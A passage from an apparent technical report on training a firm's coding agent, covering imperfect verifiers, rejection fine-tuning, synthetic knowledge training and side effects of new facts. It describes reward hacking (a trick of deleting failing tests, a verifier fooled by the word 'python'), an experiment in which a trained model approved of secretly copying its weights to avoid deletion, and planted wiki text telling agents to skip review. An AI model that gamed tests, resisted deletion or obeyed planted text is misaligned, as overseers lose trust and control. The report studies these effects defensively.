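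Models are convenient judges of work that no program can check, but they make mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some models have approved an answer that was just a colon. Adding judges helps less than it would if they were independent, because models tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate, nine leading models judging together are worth about two independent judges.

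The firm should rely on tests wherever it can and add a separate kind of evidence, such as whether a developer kept the patch for a month, because developers and tests probably miss different problems.

### How a 10% error rate can spoil most of the data

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. This seems good enough, but the quality of the accepted data also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If $p$ is the agent's true success rate, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

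$$\frac{0.10\,(1-p)}{0.95\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this to 2,000 attempts.

| True success rate | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted data that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,520 | 40 | 3% |
| 40% | 760 | 120 | 14% |
| 20% | 380 | 160 | 30% |
| 5% | 95 | 190 | 67% |
| 1% | 19 | 198 | 91% |

The verifier is the same in every row. As tasks become harder, the agent succeeds less often, so a larger share of the attempts the verifier accepts is wrong. On tasks with a success rate below about 9.5%, which are the ones the agent has most to learn from, most of the accepted data is wrong.

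More attempts don't solve the problem. If the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, sixteen attempts at a task the agent can't do have an 81% chance of producing at least one wrong example that is accepted. Accepting more of the right attempts hardly helps either. At a 5% success rate, raising the share of right attempts accepted from 95% to 100% lowers the share of accepted examples that are wrong only from 67% to 66%. Cutting the share of wrong attempts accepted from 10% to 1% lowers it from 67% to 17%.

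Real verifiers may also get worse as tasks get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. At the 49% rejection rate, 79% of the accepted data in the 5% row would be wrong.

The firm should therefore apply stricter checks to hard tasks. If 500 of its daily tasks have a 5% success rate, about 71 attempts will pass the tests, and an engineer could review all 71. The firm should also record success rates by type of task, since the overall rate can be 60% even when most of the training data for some types is wrong.

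Wrong data does more harm when the errors follow a pattern. If the model learned to reproduce the accepted attempts in the 5% row perfectly, its success rate would rise to 33%, because a third of those attempts are right. If the errors were random, a second round would raise it to 83%. But if the wrong attempts that pass all used one trick, such as deleting the failing test, 67% of the model's attempts would use that trick after the first round. The verifier would accept the trick every time, so a second round would leave the success rate near a third.

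Experiments with reinforcement learning support this reasoning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped test results at random while training a model to write code. When the flips affected whole groups of attempts, the best score stayed within 2 points of clean training at flip rates of up to 15%. By contrast, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model for matching its own typical wrong answers, and performance fell by up to 11.4%. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training.

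For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) subtracts the share of wrong attempts accepted from the share of right attempts accepted. In its analysis, learning goes in the right direction when the difference is positive and in the wrong direction when it is negative. The difference for the example verifier is 0.85, so it would be safe if its errors were random. To check for errors that aren't random, the firm should read a sample of the wrong patches that passed and look for a common trick before training on accepted patches.

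### What successes alone cannot teach

A task that the agent never solves contributes nothing to rejection fine-tuning. The firm can break the task into smaller ones, give the agent hints as STaR does, or get a demonstration from a developer or a stronger model, as ENGRAM does.

Training only on successes also discards what a model could learn from its failures. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this with a small model that rewrote strings of letters according to rules, for example replacing "dff" with "b". The model had to reduce a string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and it scored 1 for the right letter and 0 otherwise. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model had to combine several steps into one. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check whether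 each combined step was valid.

Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, while GRPO, which also uses the failed attempts, continued to improve. Both methods led the model to try shortcuts, but after rejection fine-tuning many of them were invalid. An attempt with an invalid step could still end on the right letter, and rejection fine-tuning then taught the model to copy that step.

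GRPO reduces this problem by comparing successes with failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and some habit appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO makes the habit more or less likely in proportion to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If the firm's agent makes eight attempts and four pass, a pointless command might appear in two of the passes and all four failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the passes, so it would teach the model to write the command in half its attempts. GRPO also trains on the failures. Its net effect here depends on the share of passes containing the command minus the share of failures containing it, which is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training makes the command less likely.

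Even GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same value. On a 30-step phone task, one wrong tap at step 5 can cause a failure, and the 29 good steps then get the same low value as the wrong one. Lin and colleagues addressed this by finding moments when a successful and a failed attempt showed the same screen but the agent acted differently. They trained the model to take the successful action at that point in the failed attempt. This second stage of training brought the agent's success rate to 81.0%.

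Letta's point that words can explain a failure better than a score also applies to training. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict an action's consequences and write a critique of the action. The model then used the critique to propose a better action, and the method trained the agent to choose that action in the first place. The method still needs a good verifier because it depends on the quality of the critique.

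### Self-Direction: a small adapter for each failure

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, describe Self-Direction, a system that trains on lessons from failed attempts.

1. The original model tries the task.
2. If it fails, the same model reviews the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should do instead.
3. The system trains a LoRA adapter on these examples. The trained part is at most about 0.02% of the model's size.
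4. The agent loads the adapter and tries again. If it fails again, it removes the adapter and makes a last attempt.
5. The system saves the adapter with a description of the task. When the agent later fails a similar task, a router finds the adapter with the closest description and loads it for the retry.

No stronger model helps with the lesson. The model receives only the general reason for the failure, such as a wrong answer or too many steps, and never the correct answer or the hidden tests.

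Kansal and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. GAIA contains research questions, Terminal-Bench 2.1 contains command-line tasks, and Claw-Eval uses simulated email, calendar and business software. The last column gives the share of tasks that the original model solved at least once in three separate attempts.

| Benchmark | First attempt | Self-Direction | Gain in points | Three plain attempts |
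|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.8% | 55.8% | 17.0 | 49.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7% | 65.5% | 13.8 | 64.0% |
| Claw-Eval | 64.4% | 73.3% | 8.9 | 73.9% |

Self-Direction can also make up to three attempts, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Much of the immediate gain comes from trying again. On GAIA, the agent solved 21 previously failed tasks with adapters and seven more on the final attempt without one.

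The stronger evidence for learning comes from a test on 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed. It faced each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time. Self-Direction solved only 18.9% of the tasks on all three occasions, but this was almost twice the 9.7% for plain retries.

Some lessons also helped with new tasks. Adapters from 28 failures on easy GAIA questions raised accuracy on 86 harder questions from 40.7% to 51.2%, while two attempts without an adapter reached 43%. But the benefit depended on which adapter was loaded. In a test that used the least similar one, the system solved only 9.6% of previously failed tasks, fewer than it did by retrying without an adapter.

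Keeping lessons separate may also help. A single adapter trained on all the failed GAIA tasks together solved at most 16.7% of them, compared with 18.1% for a shared text file and 27.7% for the full system. Without the seven tasks solved by the final attempt, the full system's figure falls to 20.8%, so its advantage over the text file may be small.

An important limitation for the firm is that the system uses an adapter only after the original model has failed. On Tuesday, the agent would still run the ordinary database command before it loaded the `migrate-safe` lesson. The agent also needs a test, a user or its own judgement to detect the failure. Loading likely adapters before the first attempt could prevent some repeated mistakes, but a poorly matched adapter could cause the agent to fail a task that the original model would have solved.

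Training an adapter for every failure would also take a lot of computing time. Each adapter took about eight minutes on a powerful graphics processor, most of it spent writing the examples, so 4,000 failures a day would keep about 23 processors busy all day. The firm should train adapters only for failures that recur. Kansal and colleagues tested only Qwen models, although a stronger version, Qwen3.8-27B, showed gains of similar size.

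### Choosing and inventing tasks

The most useful tasks for training are usually neither too easy nor too hard, because GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group of attempts. With eight attempts, the chance of getting both is more than 99% for a task the agent solves half the time, 34% for a task it solves 5% of the time, and 8% for a task it solves 99% of the time.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) trained a model on tasks near the edge of its ability. The model then solved more problems within 256 attempts than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But a task that a model solves only some of the time isn't necessarily useful, since it could be a puzzle about an obsolete file format. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore checks whether training on a proposed task would move the model's weights in roughly the same direction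 as training on a fixed set of reference problems.

When useful tasks run out, a model can write new ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys several systems in which a proposer invents tasks and a solver attempts them. In Absolute Zero, one model does both. It might write a short program and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one. The proposer earns a reward for tasks the solver can learn from.

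R-Zero also trains a proposer and a solver, but it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This works only while the most common answer is usually right. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Agent0 extends the idea to tool use, with one agent setting tasks and another using tools to solve them. Neither agent needs outside data.

*Explorer-Zero* (2026) generates longer tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty from eight attempts by the current solver, then trains the proposer and the solver in turn. The proposer gets no reward for tasks that are malformed or impossible to verify, and the solver never trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven versions of this kind of training and found that removing the filter caused irreversible collapse, whatever the reward.

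A system can also repair rejected tasks. AutoInteract, the method in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), uses an evaluator's comments to revise unsuitable training examples for up to five rounds. Of the rejected examples in software engineering, 35.3% gave away details of the solution and 22.2% were too hard. Revision raised the share of acceptable examples in that field from 26.6% to 50.9%.

The firm's own history is an easier source of tasks. The firm can remove a past bug fix from a copy of the code, ask the agent to repair the bug, and then run the tests that came with the original fix. These tasks resemble the firm's real work and already have a verifier. Invented tasks are more useful for rare situations, such as unusual database changes.

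People therefore still shape what such an agent learns. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, point out that in most self-improving systems people choose the tasks, the learning method and the measure of success. They argue that agents need to make more of these decisions themselves, because a fixed procedure may stop working when the tasks or their abilities change.

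### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With $n$ recorded attempts, of which $c$ succeeded, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

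If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, the model has probably become more reliable without learning to solve new problems. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models caught up with their trained versions when both could make many attempts.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this view. It compared a model with 4 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, which had raised the model's pass@1 on 120 competition mathematics problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The original model then wrote the solutions again, using the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

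The original model could therefore write most of a good solution once it had help with a few decisions. Using the original model's own first choices at the same points recovered much less of the improvement, so those decisions mattered. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so training had also made the model's attempts less varied.

*AuXSpec* (2026) gives strong evidence on the other side. It trained a model with 27 billion weights to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed one that the earlier version solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at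 256, so the earlier version might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested a larger number of attempts. On their two hardest groups of string problems, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some within 16. They found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B simplified logical circuits. The trained model also used a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases. However, both experiments were difficult because of a strict length limit, and the original models might have solved more problems by the slow method if they had been given more space.

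The evidence for agents is promising but more limited. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for and combine information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent did better in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen. However, sixteen attempts are too few to show which tasks the original model could never solve.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first, and allowed 64 attempts at each question. After reinforcement learning, the agent solved five questions it could not solve before and failed one it previously could. This difference could be due to chance. After supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, it solved three new questions and failed seven it previously could solve. This was not rejection fine-tuning, because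 the examples did not come from the agent.

A model can gain and lose abilities in the same training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had not solved in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems therefore fell, which hid the new successes.

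The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can build new abilities from partial skills, especially when tasks require the model to combine those skills and training penalizes failures. The evidence is less clear for rejection fine-tuning, which levelled off in the one direct comparison here. That method will probably mainly make the firm's agent more reliable.

Greater reliability can still feel like a new ability to a user. An agent that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so the problem would usually count as solved under pass@256. A developer who gives the agent one attempt would almost always see it fail. If training raised its success rate per attempt to 50%, the agent would become useful for that task, though its pass@256 would rise only from 72% to nearly 100%.

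## Turning documents into knowledge the model can use

The firm's manuals contain rules that the agent might need months of failed tasks to discover. Fine-tuning the model on the pages as written is the simplest way to teach it these rules, but it learns very little this way. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 7 billion weights on questions about short Wikipedia passages, without showing it the passages. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on any passage, 33.5% after training on the passage in question, and 32.2% after training on 200 passages together.

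### Why the original wording is not enough

Suppose a page states that every change to the payments database goes through `migrate-safe`. Training on that sentence makes the model more likely to produce the command after those particular words. But a later task may be to add a column to the refunds table, with no mention of the payments database.

The order in which a document states a fact also affects what the model can recall. The model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a document that names the database before the command trains it to produce the command from the name, but not the reverse. If a developer asks which database needs `migrate-safe`, the model may be unable to answer. A model trained on "A is B" often fails on questions that start from B, which researchers call the reversal curse.

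Manuals also leave many implications unstated. One page might say that the refunds table belongs to the payments database, and another might give the rule about `migrate-safe`. A new employee would put the two together, but a model trained on both pages may learn each statement and still fail to infer which command the refunds table needs.

Well-known facts are easier to learn because the web repeats them in many forms. A model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024, *Synthetic continued pretraining*), but the firm's rule appears on only one page. Repeating that page doesn't solve the problem. Yang, Band and colleagues tuned how many times they trained their model on a set of raw documents, and it still did worse on questions about them than before training. They suggest that the text was too narrow, which may have damaged the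 model's general English, and too uniform to teach the facts well.

### EntiGraph

Synthetic continued pretraining supplies the missing variety by using a language model, the generator, to turn a small set of documents into a much larger one. The model being taught then trains on the larger set in the same way as in its original training. Yang and colleagues built a generator called EntiGraph, which works in two steps.

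1. A language model lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For many pairs and triples of entities, it rereads the document and writes a passage about how they are related.

The 30 entities in a manual chapter form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short document can produce thousands of different passages. One might explain how `migrate-safe` relates to the refunds table.

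Researchers tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand these into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many, and trained a model with 8 billion weights on the result. They then tested the model on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.49% |
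| After training on EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
| Before training, with retrieval | 60.35% |
| After training, with retrieval | 62.60% |

Training gave about 80% of the benefit of retrieval, and combining the two worked best. GPT-4 scored only 51.30% without the documents, so the smaller model's gain probably didn't come entirely from what GPT-4 already knew. Simple paraphrases helped much less, and their benefit grew more slowly as the researchers added text.

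It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which knowledge consists of links between pairs of entities. The documents state a share $p$ of all possible links. At each step, the generator picks a pair at random, and if a chain of stated links connects the two entities, it writes out the links from the first entity to every other entity on the chain. After $t$ steps, the share of links the model knows is roughly

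$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $C$ is the further share that chains can reach. The formula groups these links by how easily they turn up. $\mu(k)$ is the fraction in group $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one step adds a given link from that group. As $t$ grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $p + C$. If the firm's manuals stated 5% of the links and chains could reach another 20%, no amount of synthetic text would take the model past 25%, because it can't teach rules that aren't written down and don't follow from anything that is.

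### Questions, documents and fixed prompts

EntiGraph still did worse than retrieval, and generating more text doesn't close the gap. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) trained a similar model on up to 700 million synthetic tokens from each of four generators, including EntiGraph. With all four, performance levelled off below that of retrieval. Using a stronger model to generate the text helped with synthetic documents but hardly at all with synthetic questions and answers.

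Mixing the two in equal amounts did work. On QuALITY, the mixture reached 67.0%, against about 65% for retrieval. Telling the generator to focus each document on a particular question raised the relative gain over retrieval from 2.6% to 4.4%. Across three benchmarks and two models, the full method beat retrieval in five of six cases. The comparison somewhat favours training, because the model that used retrieval hadn't been trained on any questions. Combining the trained model with retrieval produced the best result, 9.1% above retrieval alone.

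From the questions, the model seems to learn both facts and how to recall them. When Han and colleagues trained a model on QuALITY documents and questions about unrelated medical records, it still did better on QuALITY than with the documents alone. Practice at recalling facts apparently carries over from one subject to another. Questions about the QuALITY documents helped more, so the model also learned facts from them. Training on answers without a short explanation gave poor results.

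Larger models need less synthetic text to match retrieval. The researchers estimate that a model with 14 billion weights would need 102 times as much text as the original documents, and one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as much. If the firm's manuals contain 500,000 tokens, that comes to 51 million tokens for the larger model and about 407 million for the smaller one. Both estimates are rough because the researchers extrapolated them from tests with smaller amounts of text.

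Other recent methods change how the generator chooses its material. EntiGraph relates entities within one document, but the firm's rule about `migrate-safe` and its description of the refunds table are on different pages. *EmbGen* (2026) groups passages with similar meanings and writes questions from each group, which suits facts scattered across a collection. *DKL* (2026) reduces the amount of synthetic text needed. With eight times as much synthetic text, its results improved by only 2.24%, while those of a competing method, PA-RAG, improved by more than 10%.

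A much simpler method may do as well as any of these. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same seven prompts repeatedly to every document. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. With the same number of training tokens, the method matched or beat EntiGraph and several other complicated systems on three benchmarks. A set of seven good prompts is the obvious starting point for the firm.

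### SEAL: training a model to write its own lessons

A model could learn which kinds of text it learns from best, instead of relying on prompts that people design. SEAL, a system by Zweiger and colleagues, does this with two nested loops.

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. This text is called a self-edit.
2. In the inner loop, the system trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the self-edit. It then asks the adapted model questions about the passage without showing it the passage.
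3. The system repeats this with other self-edits for the same passage, starting from the same weights each time.
4. In the outer loop, it picks the self-edit that led to the best answers for each passage and fine-tunes the model to write more text like it.
5. The improved writer then starts another round with new passages.

The outer loop is ReST-EM, the form of rejection fine-tuning described earlier. The verifier is unusual because it scores a piece of text by how much another copy of the model learns from it. The researchers also tried GRPO, but training was unstable.

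They ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, using 50 passages per round, then tested the model on 200 passages it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage. The middle column shows results after training on one passage at a time, and the last column shows results after training on all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
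|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The main result is the rise from 33.5%, after training on the passage alone, to 47.0%. Almost half of that gain came from having the model write implications at all, before it had learned to write better ones. The small lead over GPT-4.1 in the middle column could be chance, since the test had 974 questions. Even so, a model with 7 billion weights wrote training text for itself about as well as a much larger model did.

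However, a different instruction would have helped more than the outer loop did. The researchers tried five instructions, and asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%.

| Instruction to the model | Before the outer loop | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
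| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Write questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

The outer loop improved every instruction by 2.5 to 11.4 points. But it takes a lot of computing, because every trial includes a fine-tuning run and a test, which together last 30 to 45 seconds. One round of 750 trials (50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three repeats of each) took about six hours on two powerful graphics processors. The loop also needs passages that come with questions and correct answers, which most manuals don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage.

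The advantage may also fade as the amount of text grows. Tang and colleagues report that generators trained by reinforcement learning start to produce texts that are too similar, so each additional one helps less. SEAL uses only five self-edits per passage. In their comparison, going from five to 27 samples per passage raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.74%. The firm would probably gain more by generating more text from good prompts than by building an outer loop.

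SEAL's second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Each self-edit specified which rotated, flipped or resized copies of the examples to train on, how large the training steps should be and how many passes to make. A model with 1 billion weights learned to choose these settings on 11 puzzles, and the researchers then tested it on eight others, with five self-edits for each. Of these 40 attempts, 72.5% produced a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop and none without training on the examples.

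This experiment was very small, and the researchers picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. One set of settings designed by people solved all eight puzzles. The result shows that a model can learn to choose training settings, but not that it can choose better ones than an engineer.

### Earlier passages fade

The firm would teach its agent more than one passage. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL eight passages in a row, updated the weights after each and retested the model on all the earlier ones. Its scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the edits accumulated, but didn't collapse completely. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, because its reward covered only the current passage.

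*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for forgetting in the reward. Its system, SCoL, takes its training text from a model trained with SEAL and learns which layers of the language model to update. These layers process text in sequence, and the model used in the paper has 28 of them. For each passage, SCoL lists up to ten layers to update, and the system trains LoRA adapters only in those layers.

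During SCoL's own training, the system tries ten such lists for each passage and scores each one by

$$r = \text{Acc}_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(b_s - \text{Acc}_s\right).$$

$\text{Acc}_t$ is the updated model's accuracy on questions about the new passage. For each earlier passage $s$, $b_s$ is the model's accuracy just after learning it and $\text{Acc}_s$ is its accuracy now, so the sum measures forgetting. $\lambda$ sets how heavily forgetting counts. If the model scores 0.60 on the new passage and its accuracy on the earlier ones has dropped by 0.15 on average, the reward with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.45. The system keeps the best update and moves to the next passage. After 50 passages, it goes back to the starting model and trains it to prefer the lists that scored higher.

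The researchers then tested the method on 100 new passages in sequence. "Immediate" accuracy is the model's score on a passage just after learning it, and "final" accuracy is its score on all the earlier passages at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Immediate | Final |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.30% | 14.64% |
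| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |

SCoL forgot far less than SEAL, but the first row shows that after learning 100 passages, the model still answered fewer questions about them than it could have with no training. The last row suggests that choosing layers separately for each passage hardly affected forgetting, since the model remembered almost as much with a fixed choice. The learned choice mainly helped with new passages.

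Even training on all 100 passages together gave only 26.52%. Wang and colleagues think this is because the model trained on statements but was tested on questions, which fits with the benefit of synthetic questions. They also tested SCoL on long documents, where they based the reward on how much more predictable each update made the text, rather than on questions. SCoL correctly answered 42.3% of questions about documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 38.0% for a model that had the whole document in its context. However, that test had only 40 documents.

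The firm should therefore combine its manuals into one training set and retrain on all of them whenever the manuals change substantially, rather than adding one page at a time.

### Doc-to-LoRA: an adapter without a training run

All these methods need a training run before the model can use anything from a new document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) does most of the training in advance. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes in a document and produces a LoRA adapter in less than a second.

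The method builds on context distillation, which teaches a model without a text to imitate the same model with it, much as Fang and colleagues did for their per-user adapters. Write $c$ for the document, $x$ for a question and $y$ for an answer. The hypernetwork $H_\phi$ learns to minimize the average over many documents and questions of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big).$$

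The first term is the original model's answer probabilities with the document in its context. The second is the adapted model's answer probabilities without the document. KL measures how far apart the two are, and is zero when they match. Training used about 3.2 million documents and passages, most of them with ten generated questions each. After training, the hypernetwork can handle a new document without being trained further.

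On a model with 2 billion weights, Doc-to-LoRA's adapter reached 82.5% of the score the model got with the passage in its context. In a comparison on 100 examples, ordinary context distillation with a limited budget took more than ten minutes per passage to reach 65.0%, while Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6% in about a tenth of a second.

With long documents, the adapter kept about 86% of the in-context score on one benchmark but only about half on two others. In a test much easier than using a whole manual, the method also found a four-digit number hidden in documents of up to about 40,000 tokens, although it had trained on texts of no more than 256 tokens.

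The adapter can also interfere with unrelated questions, which is a greater danger for an agent. Charakorn and colleagues replaced the relevant passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the usual questions. The original model scored 0.201 from its own knowledge, but the model with an adapter made from that sentence scored 0.096. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the loaded document, because its training data contained no irrelevant questions.

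The firm would also end up with one adapter per document. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines several documents by merging the hypernetwork's intermediate results and then producing a single adapter of the usual size, which worked better than merging finished adapters. According to *vSFT* (2026), other researchers have extended the approach to code repositories and agents' skills. *vSFT* itself uses a hypernetwork to turn a supervisor's written feedback into weight updates. Doc-to-LoRA could suit a document that the agent needs for an afternoon, such as a customer's specification, as long as the agent unloads the adapter afterwards. There is better evidence for using the slower methods on the permanent manual.

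### Side effects of new facts

Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model less truthful about other subjects. As fine-tuning taught Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) more new facts, its accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. One likely reason is that the training examples always give confident answers, so the model learns to do the same, even about facts it hasn't learned. Models also make more false claims when they are trained on poor text. When Yang and colleagues asked for longer summaries from memory, the model trained on raw documents added many false claims and few important true ones. The model trained on EntiGraph text added more true claims and only a few more false ones.

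Learning a surprising statement can also make a model use the statement's key words in unrelated answers, an effect called priming. The firm's agent, for example, might start running `migrate-safe` on databases that have nothing to do with payments. The probability that the model gave the key words before training predicts how strong the effect will be.

False statements cause further problems. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that this training made true and false statements in general harder to tell apart from a model's internal activity. Some false facts also persist through later training. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, trained models on several kinds of invented facts, then on other text. The facts that lasted longest contradicted common knowledge but were not completely random. A wrong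 rule in a manual could easily be of this kind.

A new fact may even change how a model behaves. For *Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behaviour*, Juggins (2026) wrote a fictional report from 2027 in which researchers conclude that certain advanced AI systems are moral persons. A generator turned the report into 6,903 documents, including news articles and patent claims, and Juggins trained a model with 32 billion weights on them. After training, the model treated the report as true on most tests of belief.

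Juggins then had another model hold five long conversations with it in each of seven scenarios. In the scenario about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although the report covered only 11 other systems. In one conversation, it approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one where it could make unauthorised payments to another AI, it behaved much like the original model. In the remaining scenario, it often made up tool calls, which obscured any effect of the new belief.

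This was a small experiment on one model, and some of the original model's conversations failed. Putting the report in the context had a stronger effect than training on a set of short questions about an AI that stole money, so training is not the only way to cause changes like these. But the changes matter more when they come from training, because a bad lesson in the weights affects every task until the next release, while a bad page in the context affects only one. The experiment also shows that a fact can have large effects in some situations and none in others. After training, the firm should therefore test how the agent behaves in the situations a new rule concerns, as well as whether it can recall the rule.

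### A procedure for the firm's manual

The firm should train its agent on rules that are often needed and seldom change, and leave the rest to retrieval. Before training, it should remove outdated pages, because models tend to repeat the statement they have seen most often, even when a newer one exists (*Memorization vs. Reasoning*, 2025). If five old pages give the previous database command and one new page gives `migrate-safe`, the model may still use the old command. Every generated passage should carry the date of its source.

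**Screening for false or planted text.** At EntiGraph's ratio, a 500-token page becomes about 175,000 tokens of generated training text, so a false sentence on that page could reappear in hundreds of forms, as could a line that an attacker slipped into the company wiki. The firm should accept only pages with a known owner and an edit history, and compare pages that cover the same subject. Where possible, it should run any commands the pages describe on a test system. A person should approve any text that loosens a safety rule, grants access or addresses the agent directly, such as "AI agents may skip the review step".

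**Generate varied text.** Using something like the seven prompts, the firm should produce about equal amounts of documents and explained questions and answers. For the payments page, these should include:

- restatements, such as "`migrate-safe` is the only approved way to alter payments data";
- questions in both directions, asking which command the payments database needs and which database needs `migrate-safe`;
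- implications, such as the command for adding a column to the refunds table;
- limits, such as a database for which the ordinary command is correct;
- questions that the manual doesn't answer, with a reply that says so.

The limits should make the model less likely to misuse `migrate-safe` elsewhere. The unanswerable questions should keep it from inventing answers as often, as the examples of refusal did for Fang and colleagues.

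**A second model can check the text against the source.** It can split each passage into separate claims and look for support for each one in the original page. The firm should drop passages with unsupported claims, and an engineer should read a random sample of the rest. If 300 sampled passages contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A set of 50,000 passages could still contain almost 500 bad ones, so the engineer should read every passage about dangerous commands.

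**The firm should test the model with questions that need two facts.** Before generating any training passages, it should reserve some pairs of facts and keep each pair from appearing together in a passage. Suppose one page lists the invoices table under the payments database and another gives the rule about `migrate-safe`. The firm would ask the model which command changes the invoices table, without showing it either page. If the model knows each fact 90% of the time, it should answer about 81% of such questions correctly, assuming that its gaps are independent. If it answers only 40%, it has learned the facts separately and can't yet combine them. The firm should then generate more passages that connect facts from different pages, and test again with pairs still kept out of training.

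## Updating the weights without losing earlier abilities

Training version 8 on payments tasks can teach it `migrate-safe`, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities such as repairing old tests.

### Why new training damages old abilities

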